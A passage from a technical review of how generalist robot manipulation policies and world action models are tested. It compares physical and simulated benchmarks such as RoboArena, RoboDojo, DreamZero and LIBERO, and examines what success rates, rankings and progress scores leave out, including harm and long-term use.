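Black and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where performance resembled that in the real homes. In one experiment, they trained versions of the model on data from mobile robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, using the same number of unique training samples for each version. Average performance on four tasks generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as a control model trained on data from the test rooms.

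So for these tasks, a policy trained in about a hundred rooms may do nearly as well in an unfamiliar room as in a familiar one. But the standard comparison used 40 rollouts per policy, so it could easily miss a gap of ten percentage points. The result also depended on training data from other robots and the web. Without that data, performance was significantly worse, even for a model trained in the test rooms.

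The robot had more trouble with new objects than with new rooms. In a separate test, it had to move one named object out of five. The researchers placed the target farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Accuracy improved with more training locations, but faster for new examples of familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar kinds, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles.

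Some of the remaining mistakes would recur every day in the same home. The robots had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets. If a robot struggled with the handles in a family's kitchen, it would fail at that task nearly every time, even if the average success rate across homes was high. A robot's arm also sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and a robot putting things away might open and close the same drawer several times.

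### RoboArena

A single laboratory can't visit hundreds of places, but several laboratories can share the work. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, recruited evaluators at seven universities that already owned the same robot, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table. They tested seven generalist policies, all of which had already worked in new environments without further training. Each comparison goes as follows:

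1. An evaluator asks a central server for a test. The server picks two policies at random and sends only the addresses of the computers running them, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene, perhaps after moving the robot to another room, and writes an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with policy A and then with policy B, from starting conditions that match as closely as possible. Each attempt ends when the robot finishes or runs out of time.
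4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.
5. The server combines the choices from all the laboratories into one ranking.

Conditions have to match only within a pair, so an evaluator in Montreal doesn't need to reproduce a kitchen in Texas. This allowed the project to cover dozens of scenes and hundreds of instructions.

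The simplest way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that A beats B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If A's ability is one unit higher, A should win 73% of the time, and with a lead of two units it should win 88%. This model treats all comparisons alike, although a task that is much too hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added task difficulty:

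$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t \, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over $T$ groups of tasks. For group $t$, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons that belong to it, $\tau_t$ is its difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is how much better or worse A does on these tasks than expected from its general ability. Each term is the probability that A solves the task and B doesn't. Nobody labels the groups in advance, so software estimates which group each comparison probably came from, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to fit the results, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

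To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task they had chosen, which turned the 612 comparisons into 4,284 rollouts, seven per task. The researchers ranked the policies by average progress across these rollouts and used that order as the reference. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the reference better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. Varied scenes seem to have mattered more than strict standardisation, at least for ranking policies.

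### Why a ranking cannot show that a policy is good enough

Suppose policy A solves 95% of tasks and policy B solves 80%, independently of each other. A alone succeeds in 19% of comparisons (0.95 × 0.20), and B alone in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). These percentages are the same if A solves only 20% of tasks and B only 5%. Under the model above, both pairs would produce the same record of wins and losses and the same gap in ability, even though the first pair might be nearly ready for use and both policies in the second fail at least 80% of the time.

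Progress scores avoid this problem because they measure each policy against the task. But RoboArena's evaluators choose the tasks, and its designers see it as an advantage that evaluators can choose harder ones as policies improve. The average score could therefore stay at 60 from one year to the next even if the policies had improved a lot. There is also no reason to think that the tasks evaluators find interesting are a fair sample of what a household would ask for. Preferences and progress scores also measure somewhat different things, and they disagreed in 11% of the comparisons, often because both policies got equally far but one moved more smoothly or decisively.

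Atreya and colleagues describe the performance of current policies as limited. The policies worked well across different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and they were more reliable at moving, pushing and toppling objects than at using tools or handling cloth. The strongest policy was a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Its common failures included freezing after a first mistake, picking up a different object of similar colour or shape, and holding the right object over its destination without letting go.

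### Which changes cost the most

It is hard to isolate causes in RoboArena because the room, the light, the objects and the instruction all change together. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned π0 on three tasks for one robot arm: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a green block inside. They then varied only the object's position (on a grid of 121 points), the table's height (three settings) and the main camera's position (three settings). After excluding arrangements that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap, they tested all 2,331 remaining combinations on the physical robot (804 for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third), at about a minute each.

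The training demonstrations covered only part of this range. The researchers had placed objects in two opposite quarters of the table, set the table to its lowest and highest heights, and put the camera behind the robot's workspace or to its right. The other two quarters, the middle height and an intermediate camera position were therefore new to the policy.

A new object position reduced performance the most on all three tasks. A new camera position reduced it slightly less, and a new table height reduced it the least. When two conditions changed together, the total loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses. But the object moved about 6 inches, the camera 2.5 feet and the table only 1 inch. Raising the table by 4 inches might have reduced performance the most. The policy also did much worse at the lowest table setting than at the highest, although the training data had equal numbers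 of demonstrations for both.

The earlier spill-cleaning trials, with their unfamiliar towel and mug, show that the look and shape of objects can matter just as much. Generalist policies seem less sensitive to lighting and background texture than to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects, according to earlier benchmarks cited by Liao and colleagues. In a home, people move cups and plates all the time. A camera fixed to the robot stays in the same position relative to the arms, but its view of the counter changes whenever the robot parks in a slightly different spot.

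There is less evidence on how the wording of instructions affects performance. Liao and colleagues kept the instructions fixed, and RoboArena's evaluators wrote a new instruction for each scene without testing paraphrases separately. According to a language model's summary of the evaluators' notes, the strongest policy followed instructions that mentioned colours or positions, and even one with a typing error, but was inconsistent when instructions had several steps. It also moved when an evaluator told it to do absolutely nothing. These are examples from individual episodes, so they can't show how often rewording causes failure. The last one is still worrying, because a person who wants to intervene may well begin by telling the robot to stop.

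Liao and colleagues needed nearly 39 hours of robot time to test every combination for three simple tasks, and each further factor would multiply the total. They therefore used the full results to test a method meant to need fewer trials. Software starts from 30 random trials, predicts the score for every untested combination, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the next trial to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. Within a limit of 100 trials, this method typically matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

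The shortcut is useful for mapping where a policy is generally strong or weak. It is probably less useful for rare events, because a prediction learned from 100 trials can easily miss a failure that occurs only in one unusual arrangement. The researchers also tested each combination only once, because the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a setup. Single trials are reasonable for mapping average performance, but they would miss most occasional failures. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave the policy extra demonstrations and its scores fell at some points on the map, which shows why a retrained policy needs new tests.

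### Shared test suites in 2026

Developers can now compare their policies on several fixed sets of physical tasks, including RoboChallenge and ManipulationNet. One of the most demanding is *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its physical half has 18 tasks, such as inserting a charger, hanging up mugs, taking Lego apart and packing a backpack, with six tasks for each of three two-armed robots. Developers can submit a policy over the internet, and staff run it at a test station with fixed cameras and lighting, restoring a stored layout before every trial. Three people who do not know which policy they are watching then score each recording for success and partial progress.

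Ten policies had completed the physical tests by 3 July 2026, with ten trials per task and 180 per policy. π0.5 did best, with a success rate of 12.8% and an average score of 22.9 out of 100. The runner-up succeeded in 7.2% of trials, and the lowest-ranked policy never succeeded. Expert human teleoperators, working under the same task constraints, succeeded every time. The robots' arms, grippers and cameras were therefore good enough for the tasks, and the failures came from the policies. (The experts did have a head start: each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data.)

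π0.5's average hides large differences between tasks. It succeeded 23 times in 180 trials, and 11 of those successes came from just two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. On seven of the 18 tasks it never succeeded. In one of these, filling a pen holder, it still earned 28% of the available points. A developer who reported only progress on that task would give a very different impression from one who reported only success.

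*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a much cheaper approach, using test stations built from small hobby-grade arms. The parts cost $359 for a one-armed station and $477 for a two-armed one. One person could supervise three stations at once, and needed about ten seconds of active work per rollout to reset the scene and record a score. The project compared seven policies on 12 tasks, with about 30 rollouts for each pairing of policy and task and 2,518 in all. Three of the policies also appear in RoboDojo's physical results.

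| Policy | Success in RoboDojo | Average score in RoboDojo | Success in ArmnetBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12.8% | 22.9 | 47.6% |
| π0 | 1.7% | 5.8 | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 (from Nvidia) | 1.7% | 5.9 | 29.4% |

π0.5 comes first in both, but its success rate is nearly four times as high in ArmnetBench. Many things could explain the gap. All of RoboDojo's physical tasks use two-armed robots, while eight of ArmnetBench's 12 tasks need only one arm. ArmnetBench's developers also trained a separate version of each policy for every task, whereas Chen and colleagues trained one version per robot. The success rate of a policy thus depends heavily on the tasks and the training recipe, and a figure quoted without them means very little.

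Small changes in a task can also have large effects. ACT, an older single-task method, put a carton of eye drops into a basket in 63% of attempts and onto a shelf in none. All seven policies failed every attempt to push a cable into a clip, about 210 attempts. π0.5 passed a cube from one arm to the other and dropped it into a basket in 86% of attempts, so it failed about one time in seven at a task it had been trained on, at the same station.

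RoboDojo's scoring is the stricter of the two. *ArmnetBench v0.1* lists several weaknesses in its own trials. Operators did not record where they had placed the objects, and they decided for themselves when to end a rollout. At one station, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except one. Differences of a few points in the ranking are therefore weak evidence that one policy is better than another, although these flaws could hardly explain a gap as wide as the one between π0.5 and ACT, which succeeded in 19.2% of its rollouts overall. Neither project tests robots in new homes. ArmnetBench used three stations in one room, and each task stayed at a single station.

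### People, long runs and harm along the way

None of these trials made a person or an animal part of the scene. Staff reset objects, could stop the robot, and were otherwise supposed to stay out of its way. In RoboArena, a new policy must first pass a trial run with a specially trained evaluator who can step in before it damages the robot, so other evaluators test only the policies that pass. The π0.5 robots worked in real homes without collision detection or separate path planning. The network set the target positions, and simple controllers moved the arms towards them. Avoiding a toddler or a cat would have depended on what the network had learned, and the researchers scored only tasks involving dishes, drawers, laundry and beds.

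The published results also do not show how often staff had to step in. RoboDojo's test station has an emergency stop, but the leaderboard lists only success and partial progress, so a run that someone stopped just before a collision could look the same as one in which the robot ran out of time. The difference matters in a home, where there may be nobody close enough to stop the robot.

The trials were also short. π0.5's longest cleaning jobs took 10 to 15 minutes, and at the workstations an operator restored the scene after every rollout, so mistakes did not carry over. ArmnetBench gives limited evidence about longer use. During the 840 rollouts at each station, the eye-drops carton and the velcro on a cable holder wore down, and one wrist camera gave slightly blurred pictures for most of the policies. A robot working alone for months would face the same wear with no technician present.

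The scores measure task progress and seldom subtract points for damage. RoboArena's progress score reflects the furthest point a policy reached, so a robot that puts a cup in place and then knocks it over can keep its points. In one comparison, both policies received full marks although one had dropped the object and picked it up again, a fall that would have broken a wine glass. The summary of RoboArena's strongest policy also lists collisions with cabinets and shelves among that policy's common failures, but the ranking doesn't count them separately.

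Some trials already collect part of this information. The Toyota team recorded events such as a dropped apple in its questionnaires, although its progress score counted only completed steps. ArmnetBench's operators could mark a rollout as successful but poorly finished, and did so in 3.5% of cases. Somebody already watches nearly every physical rollout, so asking whether the robot hit, spilled or broke anything would add a few seconds to each one. Reporting the answers with the hours of operation would give a first estimate of harm per hour.

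## Trials of policies that predict the future

Unlike the VLAs in the trials above, world action models (WAMs) predict future video as well as the robot's movements. Their developers hope this will help in scenes the robot has not encountered before. In physical trials, WAMs have made more progress than VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places, which gives some support to this hope. However, their success rates are still low, and predicting video introduces new kinds of failure.

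### How DreamZero works

DreamZero, from Nvidia, has 14 billion parameters. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started from a network that turns a still image and a caption into video. They then trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets, until it could output video and movements together. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

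$$p(O, A \mid h, \ell, q) = p(O \mid h, \ell, q)\; p(A \mid h, O, q)$$

where $O$ is the next stretch of video, $A$ the movements over the same period, $h$ the camera images so far, $\ell$ the instruction and $q$ the robot's joint readings. The first factor is video prediction: what will the scene look like if the robot does as it is told? The second is inverse dynamics: which movements would produce that video? The instruction $\ell$ appears only in the first factor. On this description it can affect the movements only through the predicted video, so a wrong video will produce wrong movements. A single network computes both factors, because Ye and colleagues expected two separate networks to fall out of step.

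The training method is flow matching. Let $z_1$ be a recorded video in compressed form, $a_1$ the recorded movements, and $z_0$ and $a_0$ random noise. Training mixes them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_\tau = \tau z_1 + (1-\tau) z_0, \qquad a_\tau = \tau a_1 + (1-\tau) a_0$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to output the direction from noise to recording, $(z_1 - z_0,\; a_1 - a_0)$. At run time it starts from pure noise and follows the direction it predicts, producing a video and a set of movements in a few steps.

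On the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, the control loop goes as follows:

1. The network takes in the instruction, the joint readings and up to about six seconds of past camera images.
2. It generates 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 movements that go with it.
3. The robot starts on those movements while the network computes the next set from newer images.
4. Software deletes the predicted frames from the network's memory and puts the real camera images in their place.

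The last step stops errors from building up from chunk to chunk, but it can't correct a mistake within the current chunk.

A simple version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute each chunk, which was far too slow because a chunk lasts only 1.6 seconds. Ye and colleagues cut this to about 350 milliseconds by splitting the work between two processors, reusing earlier calculations and lowering numerical precision. They then trained a variant, DreamZero-Flash, to generate movements while its predicted video is still mostly noise. It needs one generation step instead of four and takes about 150 milliseconds, which gives the advertised rate of 7 Hz (seven computations a second).

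DreamZero-Flash's extra speed may reduce its accuracy. On a table-clearing task with five pieces of rubbish and five dishes or utensils, the ordinary model averaged 83% task progress with four steps, and DreamZero-Flash averaged 74%. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores. With a single step, the ordinary model's progress fell to 52%.

### DreamZero against VLAs

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6. They used two versions of each VLA, one that started from a vision-language model with no robot training and one that started from the developers' released weights, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of robot data. They then trained all four versions on the same data as DreamZero.

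The AgiBot trials covered ten tasks that appeared in the training data and ten that didn't, such as ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. Four robots, in different places and with different objects, each tried every task twice, so each policy had 80 rollouts on familiar tasks and 80 on unfamiliar ones. None of the places or objects had appeared in training. A second set of trials used a single Franka arm and the public DROID dataset, with two rollouts per task.

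| Test in new places with new objects | Rollouts per policy | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: task progress | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, unfamiliar tasks: task progress | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unfamiliar tasks: task progress | 40 | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, unfamiliar tasks: success rate | 40 | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The more than twofold gain that Nvidia advertises comes from the AgiBot results, but even there DreamZero completed well under half of the average unfamiliar task. On the Franka arm, DreamZero failed nearly four times out of five at tasks it had not learned. It succeeded in nine of 40 attempts, compared with five for GR00T and three for π0.5. The exact confidence interval for DreamZero's success rate runs from about 11% to 38%, so the trial is too small to show that it finishes more tasks than GR00T.

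The VLAs without earlier robot training made almost no progress, even on easy pick-and-place tasks. Ye and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn poorly from varied, unrepeated demonstrations, but scores of zero could also mean that the training recipe suited one kind of model better than the other.

DreamZero's lead over pretrained VLAs narrowed when developers collected extra demonstrations for each task. With 12 to 40 hours of these per task, DreamZero was much better at packing fruit but only comparable at folding shirts and clearing tables, in ten rollouts per task. Predicting the future seems to help most on tasks that lack demonstrations.

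### Subgoal images in π0.7

Physical Intelligence kept the VLA and added a separate world model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a policy with about five billion parameters that can take pictures of the desired result as part of its instructions. A higher-level policy, or a person, first names the next step, such as "open the fridge door". The world model, a 14-billion-parameter image generator, then uses that phrase and the current camera views to produce pictures of how the scene should look when the step is finished. These pictures can show details that the phrase leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle. The robot requests new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds.

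Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal images. Some were real frames from later in the same recording, and others came from the image generator so that the policy would learn to work with imperfect images.

Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 with and without the pictures on several kinds of task. Earlier models without pictures already followed ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but the pictures improved π0.7's success rate on harder ones such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". They made the greatest difference when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the training data contained only the opposite task, and Ai and colleagues call them critical for success there. They also helped when a person talked the robot through loading an air fryer. π0.7 did about equally well without them on short new tasks, such as pressing down the plunger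 of a French press.

In another test, π0.7 had to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, and its training data had no examples of those arms doing laundry. The pictures again improved performance significantly. With them, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and averaged 85.6% task progress. Ten expert teleoperators who had never folded shirts with those arms made 30 attempts between them, without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and averaged 90.9% progress. Ai and colleagues don't say how many attempts the robot made, so its 80% success rate has no error bar.

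In the researchers' experiments, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar ones. They add that it is hard to establish whether a task is unfamiliar with such a large dataset, since a related skill may be in it under another label.

### Cosmos 3 on RoboArena

Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that handle text, images, video, sound and movement in one network. Nvidia trained a 16-billion-parameter version further on DROID to produce a newer WAM, which outputs movements and predicts the resulting camera views. On 30 May 2026 it ranked first on RoboArena, the blind comparison across several laboratories. This ranking is good evidence that a WAM can beat the leading VLAs in scenes its developers did not choose, but it does not show how often the policy finishes a task.

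Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* also reports a controlled test in the RoboLab simulator. It compared two policies with the same training recipe, data and computing budget, but one started from a checkpoint already trained on movement data from several domains, including driving and human hand motion. That policy succeeded in 36.8% of attempts and the other in 28.1%. Nvidia calls this clear evidence that the gain comes from the architecture, but the policies as described seem to differ in pretraining, which would make the result evidence for the extra movement data. The baseline also needs checking, because *Cosmos 3* gives exactly the same score, 28.1, for π0.5 in its summary of robot-policy results.

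### Does the robot need to imagine the future at run time?

Generating video is slow, so it matters whether the benefit comes from learning to predict or from predicting during the task. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast-WAM*. Their network learns to generate future video during training, but the part that chooses movements never receives the future frames, so turning off video generation at run time doesn't change that part's inputs. They compared this design with one that generates video and movements together, one that generates the video first, and one that never learned to predict video.

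In two simulation benchmarks, skipping the imagined future made little difference. On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM, which skips it, succeeded in 91.8% of attempts, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for the two versions that generated one. A version trained without video prediction succeeded in 83.8%. On LIBERO, Fast-WAM succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, the two versions that generated an imagined future in 98.5% and 98.0%, and the version trained without video prediction in 93.5%. In Yuan and colleagues' physical towel-folding task, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. The video-first version had the highest success rate of the four but took 810 milliseconds per computation, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. The pretrained VLA π0.5 succeeded more often and folded faster than all four. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many towels each policy attempted.

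Average scores on RoboTwin are close, but scores on some individual tasks differ widely, and generating a future can make a policy worse at a particular task. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of attempts in clean scenes and 97% in randomised ones, while the two versions that generated a future succeeded in between 50% and 57%.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training. A later test limits that conclusion to familiar conditions. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained Fast-WAM and a video-first policy on DROID with the same video network, then tested both in environments absent from the training data. On a physical robot, each policy attempted each of three tasks 20 times.

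| Test | Success without an imagined future | Success with the video generated first |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO, altered objects, positions or instructions | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| DROID simulation, new environments | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Physical robot, new environments | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The gap grew from one point in familiar conditions to 67 points on the physical robot. Asked to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never all three. It sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on an object after missing it once. A developer who tested only in familiar scenes could have removed the imagined future to save time without noticing the drop in performance.

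Both approaches almost always failed under some changes. In LIBERO-PRO, moving the objects to new starting positions cut success to 2.7% for the video-first policy and 0.9% for Fast-WAM. A different training procedure raised both figures only to about 11%. For a robot in a kitchen, this weakness matters more than a small gain in average performance.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that a robot may not need the finished video. In a flow-matching generator, each sample of noise leads to one future. During training, their method iWAM works back from a recorded future to the noise that would have produced it. It then runs the video network once from that noise and passes the network's internal signals to the part that chooses movements. At run time it draws fresh noise and again makes a single pass. On the same physical tasks it succeeded in 85.0% of attempts, and in simulation its delay was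 about one-sixth of the video-first policy's. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) also does without a finished video, instead giving the policy a short coded forecast of its coming actions.

### The dispute over what comes after VLAs

Nvidia argues that WAMs will replace VLAs. It sums up a talk by Jim Fan, one of the leaders of the DreamZero project, as "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models". The argument is based on how each model is pretrained. A VLA builds on a vision-language model, which learned to describe pictures, so it may recognise a mug without having learned what happens to the mug when a gripper closes on it. A WAM builds on a video model, which was trained on footage of many moving objects, and knowledge of how things fall or slide carries over to new rooms better than a memorised trajectory does. On this view,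 a WAM can learn from varied data, cope better with new places and adapt to a new robot with fewer demonstrations.

DreamZero supports all three claims to some degree. Training on 500 hours of varied data gave 50% task progress, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repetitive data. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks unfamiliar to the model raised progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. The evidence for quick adaptation to a new robot is more limited, since it consists mainly of examples from a model that had 30 minutes of data on that robot.

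Generalist, a robotics company, rejects the choice between VLAs and world models. It trained about 99% of the parameters of its model GEN-1 from scratch, using a dataset that now exceeds half a million hours of physical interaction. It regards pretraining on vision-language data or ordinary video as a "crutch" for a field short of robot data. With enough physical data, a developer can design the whole network for robots instead of inheriting choices made for captions or films. Generalist says it has combined ideas from both approaches for over a year, and that developers should judge a method by its results, such as a success rate above 99% after about an hour of robot data for a new task.

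The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on very different amounts of robot data. DreamZero learned from about 500 hours, and Generalist has about a thousand times as much. Video pretraining could be very valuable at the smaller scale and unnecessary at the larger one. But Generalist doesn't support its argument with a head-to-head trial, so the argument is weak evidence that video pretraining is already unnecessary. Nvidia's trials don't show how well a VLA or a network trained from scratch would perform with half a million hours of data. A fair test would train both of these and a video-pretrained model on the same robot data, in increasing amounts, and count the tasks each completes in new places.

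The best results so far also do not show a clear division between VLAs and world models. π0.7 is a VLA that uses a world model for its subgoals, and π0.5, another VLA, beat every version of Fast-WAM at folding towels. The evidence that prediction helps in new environments is fairly strong, but it seems too early to conclude that VLAs are obsolete.

### When the prediction is wrong

Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the predicted video. The robot's movements usually matched the video closely, even when the video was wrong. In one trial, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The model generated a video of the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did exactly that. In another, the robot should have opened an oven before picking up some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, and the robot got stuck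 at the closed oven with the bread in its gripper.

Both videos showed things that a robot could physically do, but they showed the wrong task or the wrong order. A prediction can also break the laws of physics. Ye and colleagues found that a five-billion-parameter version of DreamZero was prone to visual hallucinations, which led to wrong movements. It made 21% task progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the large version under the same training. In the kitchen, a video might show a soup bowl staying level in a grip that would tip it, and the robot would then carry out the unsafe movement.

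A scene can also have several reasonable futures, and the network samples one at random. Kapoor and colleagues show a robot about to grasp a pair of tongs. In the recorded demonstration, the gripper closes at the hinge and leaves the tongs slightly open. From the same starting image and instruction, the video model generated a future in which the gripper closes early around the tongs' arms and squeezes them shut. The difference is minor with tongs, but a similar difference in where the gripper holds a wine glass could determine whether it breaks.

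A monitor that compares the predicted video with the camera images would have missed the marker error, because the robot did what the video showed. Catching that error requires comparing the video with the instruction before the robot moves. A person could do this for a slow task with one picture every few seconds, but could hardly keep up with seven new videos a second.

Delay causes a different kind of failure, because the scene can change after the network makes a reasonable prediction. Ye and colleagues write that a reactive policy should respond within tens of milliseconds. DreamZero-Flash takes about 150 milliseconds per computation, and if something happens just after one computation starts, only the next can take it into account, so the response may take 300 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 30 centimetres in that time. With the four-step version, the response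 may take 700 milliseconds.

π0.7 handles delay differently. The policy itself needs at most 127 milliseconds, but its subgoal pictures take 1.25 seconds to generate, and the robot keeps working towards the old ones in the meantime. With a four-second refresh, it may be pursuing a picture based on a scene more than five seconds old. The policy also receives current camera images, so it could still react if a child moved the plate. Ai and colleagues did not report a test of what it does when the current view and the subgoal conflict.

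### Serious failures and long operation

None of these trials measured how often a robot caused serious harm or how it performed over weeks of continuous work. They report task progress, success rates and sometimes speed. Ai and colleagues come closest to measuring sustained work, counting successes per hour for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Some of their scoring rules also cover damage and collisions. A box with major damage doesn't count as a success, and a robot loses a point if it bumps into a doorway, but they don't report these events separately.

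DreamZero averaged 59.2% progress over eight rollouts on one of its unfamiliar tasks, shaking hands with a person. The score measures how much of the handshake the robot completed, not how hard the gripper squeezed or whether the person had to pull away. Even if all 160 of DreamZero's AgiBot rollouts had been free of serious failures, the rule of three would only put the rate of such failures below about 2% per rollout.

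## Simulation benchmarks and what a success score leaves out

Unlike a world model, a physics simulator uses explicit equations to calculate how the robot's movements would affect the objects around it, and renders what the robot's cameras would show. Engineers build the scenes by hand. They give each cup a shape, a weight and a friction coefficient, and write the rules for what counts as success.

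Simulated attempts are quick to run and easy to repeat. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 50 copies of a simulator at once and completed 2,000 attempts in about 18 minutes instead of 14 hours. A program can also return every object to exactly the same place, move only the camera and rerun the test, which is very hard to do on a real table.

Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate. Cloth, liquids and friction are hard to model, and small errors in lighting or shadows can make a policy trained on real images perform worse. Many developers avoid this visual mismatch by fine-tuning the policy on demonstrations recorded in the simulator, but then the test scenes may be nearly identical to the training scenes.

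### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

LIBERO is a collection of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. The usual test covers 40 of them, in four suites of ten, with 50 attempts at each task. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, found that over 70% of the papers with simulated tests used LIBERO or one of two other benchmarks. Success rate was the only main measure in 57.9% of all the papers, and only 16.7% gave confidence intervals or something similar.

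Scores on LIBERO are now close to the maximum. When Choi and colleagues reran six published policies, five succeeded in 94.7% to 97.7% of attempts, and π0.5 had the highest score. At this level, gaps of one or two percentage points may come from random seeds or from which saved copy of a network was tested.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is one of two newer benchmarks that keep LIBERO's tasks but alter the scenes. It varies the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. According to *See What Matters* (2026), these seven kinds of change divide into 21 subtypes, and each variant has one of five difficulty levels, based on how many of four reference models solved it. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a newer policy, ABot-M0, on 10,030 variants without extra training.

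| Policy | Success on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (a later version) | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% |

The LIBERO figures for the two OpenVLA policies come from the reruns by Choi and colleagues. ABot-M0 handles the changes best, but its failure rate still rises from about 3% to 20%.

Changes in geometry lower success rates the most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with a new background and 88.7% with new lighting, but only 56.4% with a new camera position and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. A method described in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) raised the last two figures to 69.7% and 66.0%, still far below the 98.3% it achieved under new lighting.

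*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% mostly reflect "rote memorization" of the training set. This seems about right for object positions, since moving the objects cut the success rates of the two world action models that Kapoor and colleagues tested to below 3%. But the conclusion is too strong to apply to every policy, because one that had only memorised LIBERO could hardly solve 80% of the LIBERO-Plus variants.

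### Policies trained on real robots

Some simulators test policies that learned only from physical robots, so the policies cannot have memorised the simulated scenes. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLAs on ten tasks under normal conditions and 15 kinds of change, with about 4,000 rollouts per model. An unfamiliar object had the largest effect on task progress. Moving the object had the second largest, lowering the average progress of both versions of π0 by 12 points. Extra clutter came third, and blur, contrast and lighting mattered least. Instructions that required general knowledge, such as a fact about an object instead of its name, had more effect than moving the camera. This is surprising because VLAs start from models trained on huge amounts of text.

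*RoboLab* has 120 pick-and-place tasks with household objects. The best of five policies, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, and the other four succeeded in 3.4% to 15.5%. With vaguer instructions for the same tasks, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%. On the most complex tasks, it succeeded 13.5% of the time but averaged 44% progress, so it often got part of the way and then failed.

On two easy *RoboLab* tasks, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of attempts under every lighting change. Its success rate was 85% when the external camera moved and 60% when the wrist camera did. A slightly bent camera mount could therefore affect a working robot more than poor lighting.

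The same model scores 97.7% on LIBERO and 28.0% on *RoboLab*, partly because RoboLab's tasks are harder and partly because the LIBERO version was trained in the simulator it was tested in.

Training data also affects which changes a policy can tolerate. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark in which all the training demonstrations come from a simulated green-screen booth. The company's own policy, the strongest of four on the tabletop tasks, succeeded in 53.9% of attempts in familiar settings and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. On three tasks for a wheeled robot, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 5.0%, although only the background and the look of the table had changed. Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that their policies tolerated visual changes because their real training data came from many different places, a variety that demonstrations from a single booth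 lack.

### One wrong setting

Mistakes in setting up a test can also distort the success rate. Choi and colleagues found that a single undocumented setting could change it by up to 55 percentage points. X-VLA, for example, succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on LIBERO, but only 42% when the software took the robot's state readings from the wrong source.

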